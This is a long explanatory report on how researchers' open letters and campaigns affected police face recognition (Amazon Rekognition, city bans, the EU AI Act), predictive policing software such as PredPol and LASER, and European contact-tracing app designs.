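Amazon attacked the second audit as soon as it came out in January 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood, who worked in the company's cloud division, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates features such as sex, while the police used facial recognition, which matches faces. He also complained that they had used an outdated version and had not reported a confidence threshold. Amazon had tested the latest version on more than 12,000 images and found no significant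 difference between six ethnic groups. It had also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at a 99 per cent threshold and found no false matches.

The distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition was sound. An error rate of 31 per cent at guessing the sex of dark-skinned women does not mean the police will misidentify 31 per cent of them, and *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticised reporters for confusing the two. Confidence thresholds also affected the audit results. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17 per cent, because it counted only answers its program gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

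But Amazon's figures were also incomplete. Any program can avoid false matches if its threshold is high enough, and Wood did not report how many true matches the software missed at 99 per cent. Outsiders could not easily check this, because Amazon ran Rekognition only on its own servers, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tested software that companies submitted to it.

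In April 2019 a group of AI researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* that at least 25 had signed when the letter came out. The signers included Gebru, Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon.

In the letter, which VentureBeat quoted at length, the signers said that Wood and a colleague had "misrepresented the technical details" of the audit. They argued that facial analysis and recognition are closely related and that developers can use the same data to train both, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. In reply to Amazon's assurance that an officer would always make the final decision, they warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer more than they should.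 They asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police because no law or required standard protected civil liberties.

Later evidence supported the researchers on bias. In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition programs. When the programs checked whether two photographs showed the same person, many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST did not test Amazon's Rekognition, so the size of any bias in its matching remained unknown.

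The letter gave the campaign a "uniquely authoritative voice", according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*. Buolamwini presented the findings to Congress the following month, and her written testimony (Buolamwini, 2019) cited both audits. Orlando's police stopped using Rekognition in 2019, which The Next Web (2020) attributed to technical errors and ethical concerns. Amazon did not change its policy.

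### Three companies in four days

George Floyd died on 25 May 2020, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. The letter also called for police reform and welcomed a House bill on police misconduct (Fortune, 2020). On 9 June, more than 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to end its contracts with the police, according to VentureBeat. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on 10 June. The next day, Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police departments until Congress had regulated it.

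Amazon explained its decision in two short paragraphs. It wrote that it had long wanted stronger regulation and that Congress now "appears ready to take on this challenge", so a year might give legislators time to act. It did not mention the protests, bias or any of the letters. Organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software.

According to Gizmodo, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, pointed out that Amazon's announcement did not specify whether the company would stop selling the product or only stop its use, or whether development would continue. Courthouse News (2020) reported that Amazon also did not answer questions about whether the pause covered federal agencies.

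On 18 May 2021, three weeks before its moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Fight for the Future's *Breaking news* (2021) called this a victory for a coalition of more than 20 organisations that had begun a new campaign a week earlier. But Amazon had to decide by 10 June anyway, and Congress had not passed the law the company said it was waiting for.

### What the letters contributed

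The protests are the best explanation for the timing. The experts' case had changed between April 2019 and June 2020 only in that NIST had strengthened it, and Amazon had already ignored that for six months. Kade Crockford, who ran the ACLU's technology program in Massachusetts, wrote in an article published with the ACLU's Florida branch that Amazon and Microsoft had "rebuffed our demand" until Floyd's murder. Crockford had also told Salon (2020) that when the ACLU first asked, it did not expect Amazon to agree.

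IBM's decision probably added to the pressure on Amazon. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020), argued that it "really put Amazon in political danger" because IBM had written to Congress just as legislators were considering police reform. IBM had less to lose by going first because it was not a large seller of face recognition. The coalition had sent its letters to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so IBM's withdrawal is also evidence that a company could make the same choice without being the coalition's target, although the audits had named IBM twice.

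The letters and audits may still have determined what the companies offered in response to the June 2020 protests. The protesters were angry about police violence, and a technology company could have responded with a donation or a statement of sympathy. Two years of campaigning had made face recognition the obvious thing for Amazon to give up. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* attributed the sudden move to years of pressure and called the audits instrumental. Amazon's stated condition, a law from Congress, was also closer to the researchers' demand than to the civil liberties groups' demand for a permanent end. This is weak evidence of influence, because Amazon had been calling for some form of regulation since 2018.

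The companies gave up little money. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to American police departments. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2019 that the Oregon sheriff's office paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. Amazon's long refusal therefore probably had less to do with this revenue than with keeping governments as customers for its other services and not letting employees or campaigners decide who could buy from it.

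### City bans and other suppliers

Campaigners had more direct success with city councils, whose bans applied to software from any company, not just Amazon. In May 2019, a year before Amazon's moratorium, San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer. Several ACLU branches campaigned for such laws while the national coalition was writing to companies. Buolamwini testified to Boston's council in support of a proposed ban on 9 June 2020, and the council passed it two weeks later.

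The difference mattered because specialist suppliers had already taken much of the market. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Clearview AI, a start-up, had copied more than three billion photographs from websites and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its search tool in the previous year. Clearview had no large consumer business to protect and few employees likely to protest. It kept selling to the police after June 2020, as did older suppliers such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France.

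The three large companies' promises also had gaps. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric platform for the British government that would include face matching for the police. IBM said this was not the general-purpose product it had given up. In January 2024 an official list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. The entry did not mention identifying people by their faces, but whether Amazon's moratorium covered the FBI's use depended on its scope, which Amazon had not defined.

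Some governments reversed their bans when crime rose. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's permission, but a year later it replaced that law with one that permits the technology. To be bought under the new law, a program must find at least 98 per cent of true matches in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups, a requirement that reflects the auditors' complaint about unequal errors. New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022.

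Police in other cities evaded local limits on facial recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. In 2025 it found that, for two years, police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras, although the city's law allowed only searches for particular suspects.

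### The European Union's exceptions

The European Union went further than Congress by writing limits on police face recognition into its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the law included a ban on police use of live recognition in public places, with broad exceptions. That June, more than 170 civil society organisations published an open letter calling for a complete ban on biometric systems that enable mass surveillance. The EU's data protection authorities asked that same month for a general ban on recognising people in public places, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate.

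The European Parliament adopted the campaigners' position on live recognition in June 2023 by removing the exceptions to the proposed ban. The member governments wanted to keep them, and the two sides compromised that December. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, along with bans on some kinds of crime prediction and on building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

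Under the final law, the police may use live recognition in public places for three purposes, if national law allows it:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

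A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use of live facial recognition in advance. In an emergency, police can begin first but must request approval within 24 hours. The Act lets police search recorded footage for a much wider range of crimes, but it classes these searches as high-risk and sets conditions for them. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security or military purposes.

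The campaigners did not get their ban, but the exceptions became narrower during the negotiations. The Commission had originally proposed allowing searches for suspects in 32 kinds of crime, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. The final list has 16 kinds of crime and a higher sentence threshold. Parliament deserves most of the direct credit because the governments needed its vote. The letters helped supporters of a ban in Parliament show that it had outside backing, though their effect on individual members is unknown.

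In March 2025 Hungary changed its law so that police could use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest's Pride march. Campaigners argued that this broke the AI Act. That depends partly on whether a search made soon after a camera records a face counts as live recognition, which the Act does not allow for minor offences such as attending a banned march.

### Better software and wider use

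The accuracy argument is much weaker than it was in 2018. In NIST's continuing tests, the best programs can search millions of police photographs and miss the right person well under 1 per cent of the time. At the same threshold, only about three in every thousand searches for someone who isn't in the database return a false match. Those results come from good photographs. False-match rates still vary with race, sex and age, though by much less in some programs than in others.

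American immigration officers now use face recognition on the street. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, an app that lets ICE officers photograph someone and search about 200 million images in government databases. According to an official document that the site later published, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years, even if they are citizens. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who had opposed ICE's vetting software in 2018, said ICE had told his staff that its officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, they were giving the software the kind of authority that worried the researchers who wrote about automation bias. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had given two different wrong names for one woman in custody. Amazon's moratorium did not affect the app, because the Department of Homeland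 Security listed NEC as the supplier.

British police, who are not bound by the EU's rules, use live facial recognition far more openly. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, about one per 300,000 faces, far fewer than critics expected in 2018. Eight of the ten involved black people. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the police's live recognition vans from 10 to 50.

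The results were worse for the program that British police use to search photographs of people they have arrested. Tests published by the Home Office in December 2025 found that, at one setting, it returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders had learned of the bias more than a year earlier and had ordered a higher threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the police leaders restored the lower threshold a month later.

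## Letters and boycotts against predictive policing

Police use predictive policing software to try to predict where the next crime will happen or who will commit it. About a third of large American police agencies used such software by 2017, according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020). In 2019 and 2020, academics attacked it in three open letters: one to the authorities in Los Angeles, one to fellow mathematicians and one to a scientific publisher.

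### Forecasts of places and scores for people

PredPol, the best-known program for forecasting places, came out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Its designers borrowed a model of earthquakes. A burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while, much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. The program estimates the crime rate in a small area at time *t* as

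*μ* + Σ *θω*e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>.

Here *μ* is the area's usual rate, and the sum adds a term for each past incident, which occurred at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. *θ* is how many further crimes an incident is likely to set off, and *ω* is how quickly its influence fades.

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used PredPol to predict thefts of and from vehicles. The program analysed ten years of crime records and marked boxes of about 500 by 500 feet where these crimes seemed most likely in the next 12 hours. Officers drove to the boxes when they had no calls to answer.

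The department also scored people through a program called Operation LASER. Analysts originally gave five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on the person's record. They added a point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The 12 people with the most points in each police area went on a list of "Chronic Offenders", and officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car. Officers could not legally stop someone just for being on the list, but a listed person's score went up if officers stopped them and recorded a contact that involved a gun.

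Chicago's police had a similar list of about 400 people. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) begins with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no history of violence. A police commander visited him in 2013 to warn him not to commit crimes.

### How patrols can confirm a forecast

Police records show the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed, and officers notice more crime where they spend more time. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and an officer who visits either one has a one in ten chance of finding a crime. Past patrols favoured North, so 80 of the 100 crimes on file come from there. If the software divides the next 1,000 visits in the same proportion, officers find 80 crimes in 800 visits to North and 20 in 200 visits to South. The new figures match the forecast, so the software looks accurate even though the two districts have the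 same amount of crime.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that their model allocates patrols worse when two districts have slightly different crime rates than when the rates are equal. If officers find a crime on 11 per cent of visits to one district and 10 per cent of visits to the other, the first should get about 52 per cent of patrols. In the model it eventually gets all of them, because each crime found there leads to more visits.

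The feedback loop can take a very long time to concentrate patrols in one district. If the two districts start with equal records and no record ever expires, the busier one gets nine-tenths of patrols only after the number of recorded crimes has grown billions of times over. The loop works much faster in software that gives old records less weight, as PredPol does. When Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods and let one record in a hundred expire each day, patrols converged within 1,000 days on a single neighbourhood whose fair share of patrols was 57 per cent.

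Calls from residents weaken the loop, because they reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If the model counts these calls and the crimes that officers find equally, the district with the 10 per cent rate gets 46.4 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 47.6 per cent, a trivial error. But this result assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, which Ensign and colleagues doubted.

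They also proposed a fix that doesn't change the software. The department would leave out of the data a larger share of the crimes officers find in districts they visit more often. In the example, it would discard 80 per cent of the 80 new crimes from North and 20 per cent of the 20 from South. That leaves 16 from each, which correctly shows that the districts are equal.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had given the first prominent demonstration of racial bias in predictive policing. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime and compared the results with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents.

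PredPol's chief executive, Brian Macdonald, said in KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* (2020) that the company never used arrest data or predicted drug crimes, and kept to crimes with "a clear victim", such as car theft. Lum had already answered the point about arrests in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), explaining that the Oakland data were crime reports too. Macdonald's point about drugs is stronger. Officers discover most drug offences themselves, whereas owners usually report a stolen car, so the feedback loop was probably much weaker for the crimes Los Angeles used PredPol to predict.

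Bias can also enter through residents' reports. In 2021 journalists found millions of PredPol's real forecasts, for 38 police agencies, on an unprotected server linked from the LAPD's website. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that the software had repeatedly sent patrols to poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. This shows that leaving race out of the data had not spread patrols evenly, though it does not prove that the forecasts were wrong about where crime was.

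### What the tests found

The defenders' best evidence was a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions and two districts in Kent, England, which George Mohler and colleagues published in 2015. Officers patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm on some days and by human crime analysts on others, with the days assigned at random. The analysts could use any information and methods they liked. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. Patrolling the algorithm's boxes reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice the reduction from patrolling the analysts' boxes.

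A second study of the same experiment found no significant difference in the share of minority residents among the people arrested between patrols directed by the software and those directed by analysts. That suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts. But if the analysts already sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often, software that did the same would produce the same result.

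Five of the trial's seven authors owned shares in PredPol, according to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Demand Letter to the LA Police Commission* (2019). One of them, the UCLA mathematician Andrea Bertozzi, disclosed her investment in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2019), where she defended the research by pointing to more than 15 peer-reviewed publications. Peer reviewers can check a paper's statistics, but their review does not make up for the lack of a trial run by people with no stake in the company.

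Journalists later checked PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes reported to the police. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that they left out forecasts for places officers had visited, because a patrol might have scared off the criminal and made a good forecast look wrong. Of the remaining 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The success rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and serious assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

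Both results can be right, because the trial compared the software with analysts, while the journalists counted how often its predictions were correct. Crime in one small box during one shift is rare. If a box picked at random had a one in 2,000 chance of a crime and PredPol's boxes had a one in 200 chance, the software would be ten times better than guessing, but officers would find nothing on 199 visits out of 200. Nobody has published the chance for a random box in Plainfield, so the low success rate doesn't establish whether PredPol was better than guessing, though it does mean that a single forecast was of little use to an officer. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that his department had hardly used the software before getting rid of it.

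### The academics' challenge in Los Angeles

In 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, called on the city to dismantle PredPol and LASER. It also requested an audit by the inspector general, who reports to the civilian commission that oversees the police (Courthouse News' *Activists Call For an End to LA's Predictive Policing Program*). Campaigners crowded a commission hearing that summer, and Courthouse News reported that the commissioners agreed to order a review.

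The review, published in March 2019, strongly criticized LASER. Police areas chose Chronic Offenders inconsistently, and nobody supervised the list centrally. Officers had recorded no follow-up for 192 of the 637 people on it. Up to a third of the hours police had supposedly spent in LASER's crime zones came from cars parked at police stations inside them.

The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime either. The department had two systems for measuring how long officers spent in the boxes. For the Harbor area in 2018, one recorded 9 hours and the other recorded 373. In January 2019, about 74 per cent of the 24,247 recorded visits lasted less than a minute. Visits that short are unlikely to have harmed residents much or prevented much crime. The inspector general recommended better data and independent evaluations but did not tell the department to stop using PredPol.

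In April 2019 the LAPD scrapped the Chronic Offender list, but Police Chief Michel Moore argued against eliminating PredPol, according to Courthouse News. That year 68 UCLA professors and graduate students wrote to the LAPD condemning the work of Jeffrey Brantingham, the UCLA anthropologist who co-founded PredPol (Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, *Stop LAPD Spying Sues LAPD for Communications with Widely Condemned UCLA Professor*, 2021). In October more than 450 academics from UCLA and other universities signed a letter organised by the coalition. They demanded an end to PredPol and challenged the "ethics and merits" of Brantingham's research.

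The letter failed at first. On 15 October 2019 the commissioners approved the police department's report on its data programs, and the coalition accused them of wilfully ignoring the academics. In its *Letter to LA Police Commission re Predpol* (March 2020), the coalition was still protesting against PredPol's "continuing use".

### Why the department dropped PredPol

A police memo dated 15 April 2020 ended the use of PredPol immediately. The memo, quoted by BuzzFeed News, cited the mayor's freeze on new contracts and a financial crisis caused by the pandemic. Hamid Khan, a coordinator of the coalition, disagreed, saying, "This was clearly the community rising up."

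The department's explanation is believable. Eight days after the memo, the Los Angeles Police Department (2020) told the city council in a letter that this was one of the darkest economic times for the city. PredPol had been free when the inspector general reviewed it a year earlier, but Moore now expected it to cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). If the free arrangement was ending, the freeze on new contracts could have stopped the program even without the campaign against it.

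But the department still decided that PredPol was not worth an exception. The inspector general had found no firm evidence that it worked, and keeping it would have meant more angry meetings. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told KQED that with enough public pressure it was "an easy decision to just pull the plug". If money had been the only obstacle, the department might have gone back to PredPol after the city raised police spending again in 2021, but it did not.

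The pandemic probably determined when PredPol ended, and years of criticism probably made it easy to cut. The 450 academics were a small part of that criticism. They wrote after the review had appeared, and the memo came six months after their defeat at the commission. The case that local organising ended LASER is much stronger, because campaigners asked for the audit, the commissioners ordered it, and the department dropped the list within weeks of the audit's publication. LASER was still spreading at the time, and the last five of the city's 21 police areas were due to adopt it in 2019.

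Data-driven policing continued in another form. The department announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the same month it dropped PredPol, according to the AI Now Institute. In July, the coalition objected that the plan put the department's vast surveillance system into operation (*Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020)).

### The mathematicians' pledge

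On 15 June 2020, three weeks after George Floyd's murder, a group of mathematicians wrote to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, calling on fellow mathematicians to stop collaborating with the police and asking for public audits of any algorithm that could do serious harm. The organisers included Tarik Aougab of Haverford College and Jayadev Athreya of the University of Washington. More than 1,400 people signed within weeks, and the total later passed 1,500, according to an article republished by Haverford College.

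The signers singled out PredPol because of the feedback loop. They also objected that mathematics gave police decisions an unearned appearance of scientific authority. PredPol had helped organize a workshop on predictive policing at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, and Athreya argued that such an event signals to mathematicians that their community values the work.

By then, several of the best-known decisions against predictive policing had already been made.

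| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Santa Cruz, California, stops using PredPol | A new police chief wants a more community-focused approach |
| April 2019 | Los Angeles scraps LASER's list of people | The inspector general's criticisms |
| April 2020 | Los Angeles stops using PredPol | The pandemic budget |
| 15 June 2020 | Mathematicians publish their letter | |
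| 23 June 2020 | Santa Cruz bans predictive policing by law | Biased data and lack of scientific proof |

Only the Santa Cruz ban came after the letter. It followed eight days later, but by then the city's police had not used the software for three years. The mayor, Justin Cummings, cited the growing agreement among academics that biased police data lead to biased forecasts, but he could have taken that from research published well before the pledge.

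The pledge came about a decade too late to work as a threat to withhold labour. PredPol had needed mathematicians when it was developing its method, and about 25 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics had worked on Bertozzi's wider crime research. By 2020 the algorithm had been published for years, and outsiders such as Lum and Isaac could run their own copy. A boycott might slow the next product, but it could not stop the police from using PredPol.

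The boycott had more effect within mathematics. Organisers cancelled a prestigious lecture that Bertozzi was due to give in 2021, and student chapters of the Association for Women in Mathematics demanded that she not receive the prize money or plaque either (*Letter to AWM from student chapters*). The American Mathematical Society took no official position on the boycott, according to a *Nature* report reposted by Portside. In October 2020, its journal printed the pledge, Aougab et al. (2020), in *Letters to the Editor* alongside three letters opposing it. Ingrid Daubechies, one of the world's most famous mathematicians, co-wrote one of them. The Just Mathematics Collective's *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020) later defended the boycott.

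A complete boycott also has a drawback, because Ensign and colleagues' repair would be useless unless someone who understood it helped a police department install it. The signers could reply that a department would advertise the mathematician's help whether or not it used the repair. Public audits are a reasonable compromise, since mathematicians can examine police software for a city council without working for the police.

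### The letter to Springer

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". The university claimed that software described in the paper could tell from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal, with 80 per cent accuracy and no racial bias. It also said that the publisher Springer would print the paper in a book series.

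Researchers and activists including Chelsea Barabas, Audrey Beard, Theodora Dryer, Beth Semel and Sonja Solomun responded in June as the Coalition for Critical Technology. Their open letter asked Springer to withdraw the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and it asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. More than 1,000 researchers and others had signed when VentureBeat published *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*, and the total later exceeded 2,000.

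The signers' main argument was that software trained on photographs labelled by arrest or conviction can learn only what arrested or convicted people look like, not what criminals look like. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the software will learn to recognise that group, and a high accuracy score will only show that it has learned the pattern of arrests.

Even at the claimed accuracy, most of the people the software flagged would be innocent if few of those scanned were criminals. Total Information Awareness had the same problem.

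Springer did not publish the paper. It told VentureBeat that it had rejected the paper on 16 June, after peer review, and had informed the authors on 22 June, at about the time the coalition's letter came out. If Springer's account is accurate, the letter did not cause the rejection. Critics had been attacking the paper online since the announcement in May, which may have made the reviewers or editors more careful. The letter's broader demands went largely unmet, since publishers adopted no general ban on such research.

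### From PredPol to newer tools

PredPol, the best-known name in predictive policing, renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the larger company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and bought its patents. SoundThinking already sold a patrol-planning program, ResourceRouter, which grew out of an older PredPol competitor called HunchLab.

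British authorities have kept working on tools that score people. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 11 police forces had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour. That April the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents on a Ministry of Justice study in which researchers looked for characteristics that make someone more likely to kill. The study was first called the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry said that it was only research and used data only on people with convictions, which Statewatch disputed. Murder, like terrorism, is rare enough that most people with a high score will never commit it. In January 2026 Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, described plans to use predictive tools to find the 1,000 men in England and Wales who pose the greatest danger to women and girls,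 an aim that closely resembles that of the Chronic Offender list.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has prohibited software that uses only profiling or a person's personality traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. In 2022 the legal charity Fair Trials and dozens of other groups called for a ban that also covered forecasts of crime in particular places. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have banned such forecasts, but the final law generally does not.

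The word "solely" could also allow many systems that score people. LASER's analysts counted arrests and gun incidents and reviewed each case by hand, so a European police force could argue that a similar list was legal. A program that predicted crime from a face alone, like the one in the Harrisburg paper, would be much harder to defend.

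## European scientists' letters on contact-tracing apps and message scanning

The mathematicians who boycotted PredPol in June 2020 objected to finished software. Security researchers had better timing two months earlier, when they wrote about Covid-19 contact-tracing apps while European governments were still choosing the designs. Germany changed its design within days and Britain within two months. Since 2023, many of the same researchers have written repeatedly about a European Union plan to search private messages for child abuse material. That dispute continues, and the negotiators plan to meet again on 8 December 2026.

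### Two ways to build a contact-tracing app

A contact-tracing app warns people who have been near someone with the virus. The European apps detected nearby phones using Bluetooth, a short-range radio. Each phone broadcast a random-looking number that changed every few minutes and logged the numbers it received from other phones, so the app did not need to know where anyone was. The designs differed in who created the numbers and who compared them after a positive test.

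The German-led project Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT) favoured a centralised design. The health authority's server gave each phone a permanent pseudonym and encrypted it in many ways to produce the changing numbers. After a positive test, the patient's phone uploaded the numbers in its log. The server decrypted them to find the pseudonyms of the phones that had been nearby, then alerted those phones.

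A government with such a server could learn far more than whom to warn. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), a paper that proposes another protocol, points out that anyone with the decryption keys could track every registered user. Officials with Bluetooth receivers at a railway station and a political rally, for instance, could tell that the same phone had been at both. The uploads would also gradually reveal the social graph, the record of who met whom. Suppose an app has ten million users, 100,000 of them test positive, and each uploads the numbers of 100 other people. The server would hold ten million links, an average of one per user. If the contacts fell at random, about 63 per cent of users would appear on at least one patient's list, although only 1 per cent had tested positive. The server would list users under pseudonyms, but an official who recognised a pseudonym's owner once could attach a name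 to it.

*Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the main alternative, DP-3T. Each phone makes its own numbers from a secret key that changes every day. After a positive test, the patient's phone uploads only its own keys from the days when the patient was contagious. Every other phone downloads these keys, recreates the numbers and looks for them in its own log. The server never receives anyone's contacts. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) explains that the patient's phone then switches to a new random key, so nobody can use the published keys to recognise it later.

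DP-3T also had a privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) summarises an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralisation opened new lines of attack because everyone received some information about infected users. If you met only one person on Tuesday and your phone reported a contact that day, you would know who was infected. A shop with Bluetooth receivers could retrace an infected customer's route through the building. *Contact Tracing Made Un-relay-able* (2020) describes a second version of DP-3T that improved privacy but made phones download more data. The centralised design exposed everyone's information to the government, while DP-3T exposed some infected users to people nearby. DP-3T also left epidemiologists without a central record of how the virus was spreading.

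### The statement of April 2020

Several members of PEPP-PT had created DP-3T as an alternative within the same effort, according to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020). In mid-April some leading universities left PEPP-PT, complaining of secrecy and a shift towards a central server. About 300 researchers then signed the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), dated 19 April. They came from more than 25 countries, according to SCMP's *European scientists warn coronavirus contact tracing apps could result in mission creep*.

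The signers wanted governments to reject "without further discussion" any system that could reconstruct the social graph. They wrote that apps should be voluntary and open to public inspection, and that designers should always choose the most private option that worked. They also wanted governments to be able to switch the system off and delete the data after the crisis. A government could accept all of these demands and still launch a contact-tracing app.

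The signers were not neutral between the designs. All eight press contacts they listed had co-written the DP-3T white paper. But these eight gave the design away as open-source code, so they did not stand to profit from it as PredPol's academic shareholders did, and most of the 300 signers had not co-written the paper. The signers also had some official support already, as the European Parliament had called for decentralised storage two days earlier.

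### Germany, Britain and France

Jens Spahn, Germany's health minister, still backed the centralised design on Friday 24 April. On Sunday 26 April, a week after the statement, he and Helge Braun, the chancellor's chief of staff, announced that Germany would build a decentralised app.

Apple and Google had already limited governments' options before the scientists wrote. An ordinary iPhone app could not reliably broadcast over Bluetooth while its owner was using another app or had locked the screen. On 10 April the two companies announced a joint system that would remove this limit, but only for decentralised apps. *SpreadMeNot* calls their protocol very similar to DP-3T. A government that wanted a central server had to persuade Apple to lift the restriction or ask people to keep the app open as they moved around. A senior German official told Reuters that Apple had refused to change its position,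 which left no alternative.

Britain tested its centralised app on the Isle of Wight in May. It detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. On 18 June the government abandoned it for the Apple and Google system.

| | Germany | Britain | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Centralised | Centralised | Centralised |
| Objections at home | Six digital-policy groups wrote to ministers on 24 April | More than 170 academics published a letter on 29 April | Several hundred security specialists signed a warning in late April |
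| Decision | Decentralised, 26 April | Decentralised, 18 June | Centralised app launched on 2 June |

The comparison with France weakens the theory that the letter decided the matter. French researchers had also signed the April statement, DP-3T was available to France as well as Germany, and Apple refused the French too. France kept its central server anyway, mostly because ministers did not want two American companies to dictate health policy. In its first three weeks, the French app had about 1.9 million downloads and sent 14 warnings. Low infection rates that June explain part of this, but the iPhone problem probably contributed. The app that replaced it in October was also centralised.

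In Britain the letters seem to have mattered little. Ministers had read them by the end of April and went ahead with the trial, then gave up when the app failed on iPhones. The evidence that the letters mattered is stronger in Germany. Apple's refusal had forced the government to choose between switching designs and taking the French route, which looked much worse once Germany's own security experts had rejected it. Busvine noted that one signer, Michael Backes, ran Germany's CISPA research centre for information security. If Apple had given way, Germany might well have kept the central server for longer, whatever the signers wrote.

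DP-3T probably had more influence than the statement. It gave ministers a working alternative, so they could change course without giving up the app, and Switzerland released a pilot on 25 May. DP-3T may also have influenced Apple and Google, which published their plan a week after the first version of the white paper, though the similar designs do not prove it.

The signers worried about mission creep, the gradual spread of a system to new purposes. This happened in Singapore, where the government had promised to use its centralised system only for contact tracing but acknowledged in January 2021 that police could use the data in criminal investigations. Germany and Britain shut down their apps in 2023.

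### The EU plan to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed an EU law called the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which critics call "Chat Control". Under the proposal, a court or independent authority could order a messaging company to search its service for known abuse images, new ones, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Such an order could cover everyone on the service.

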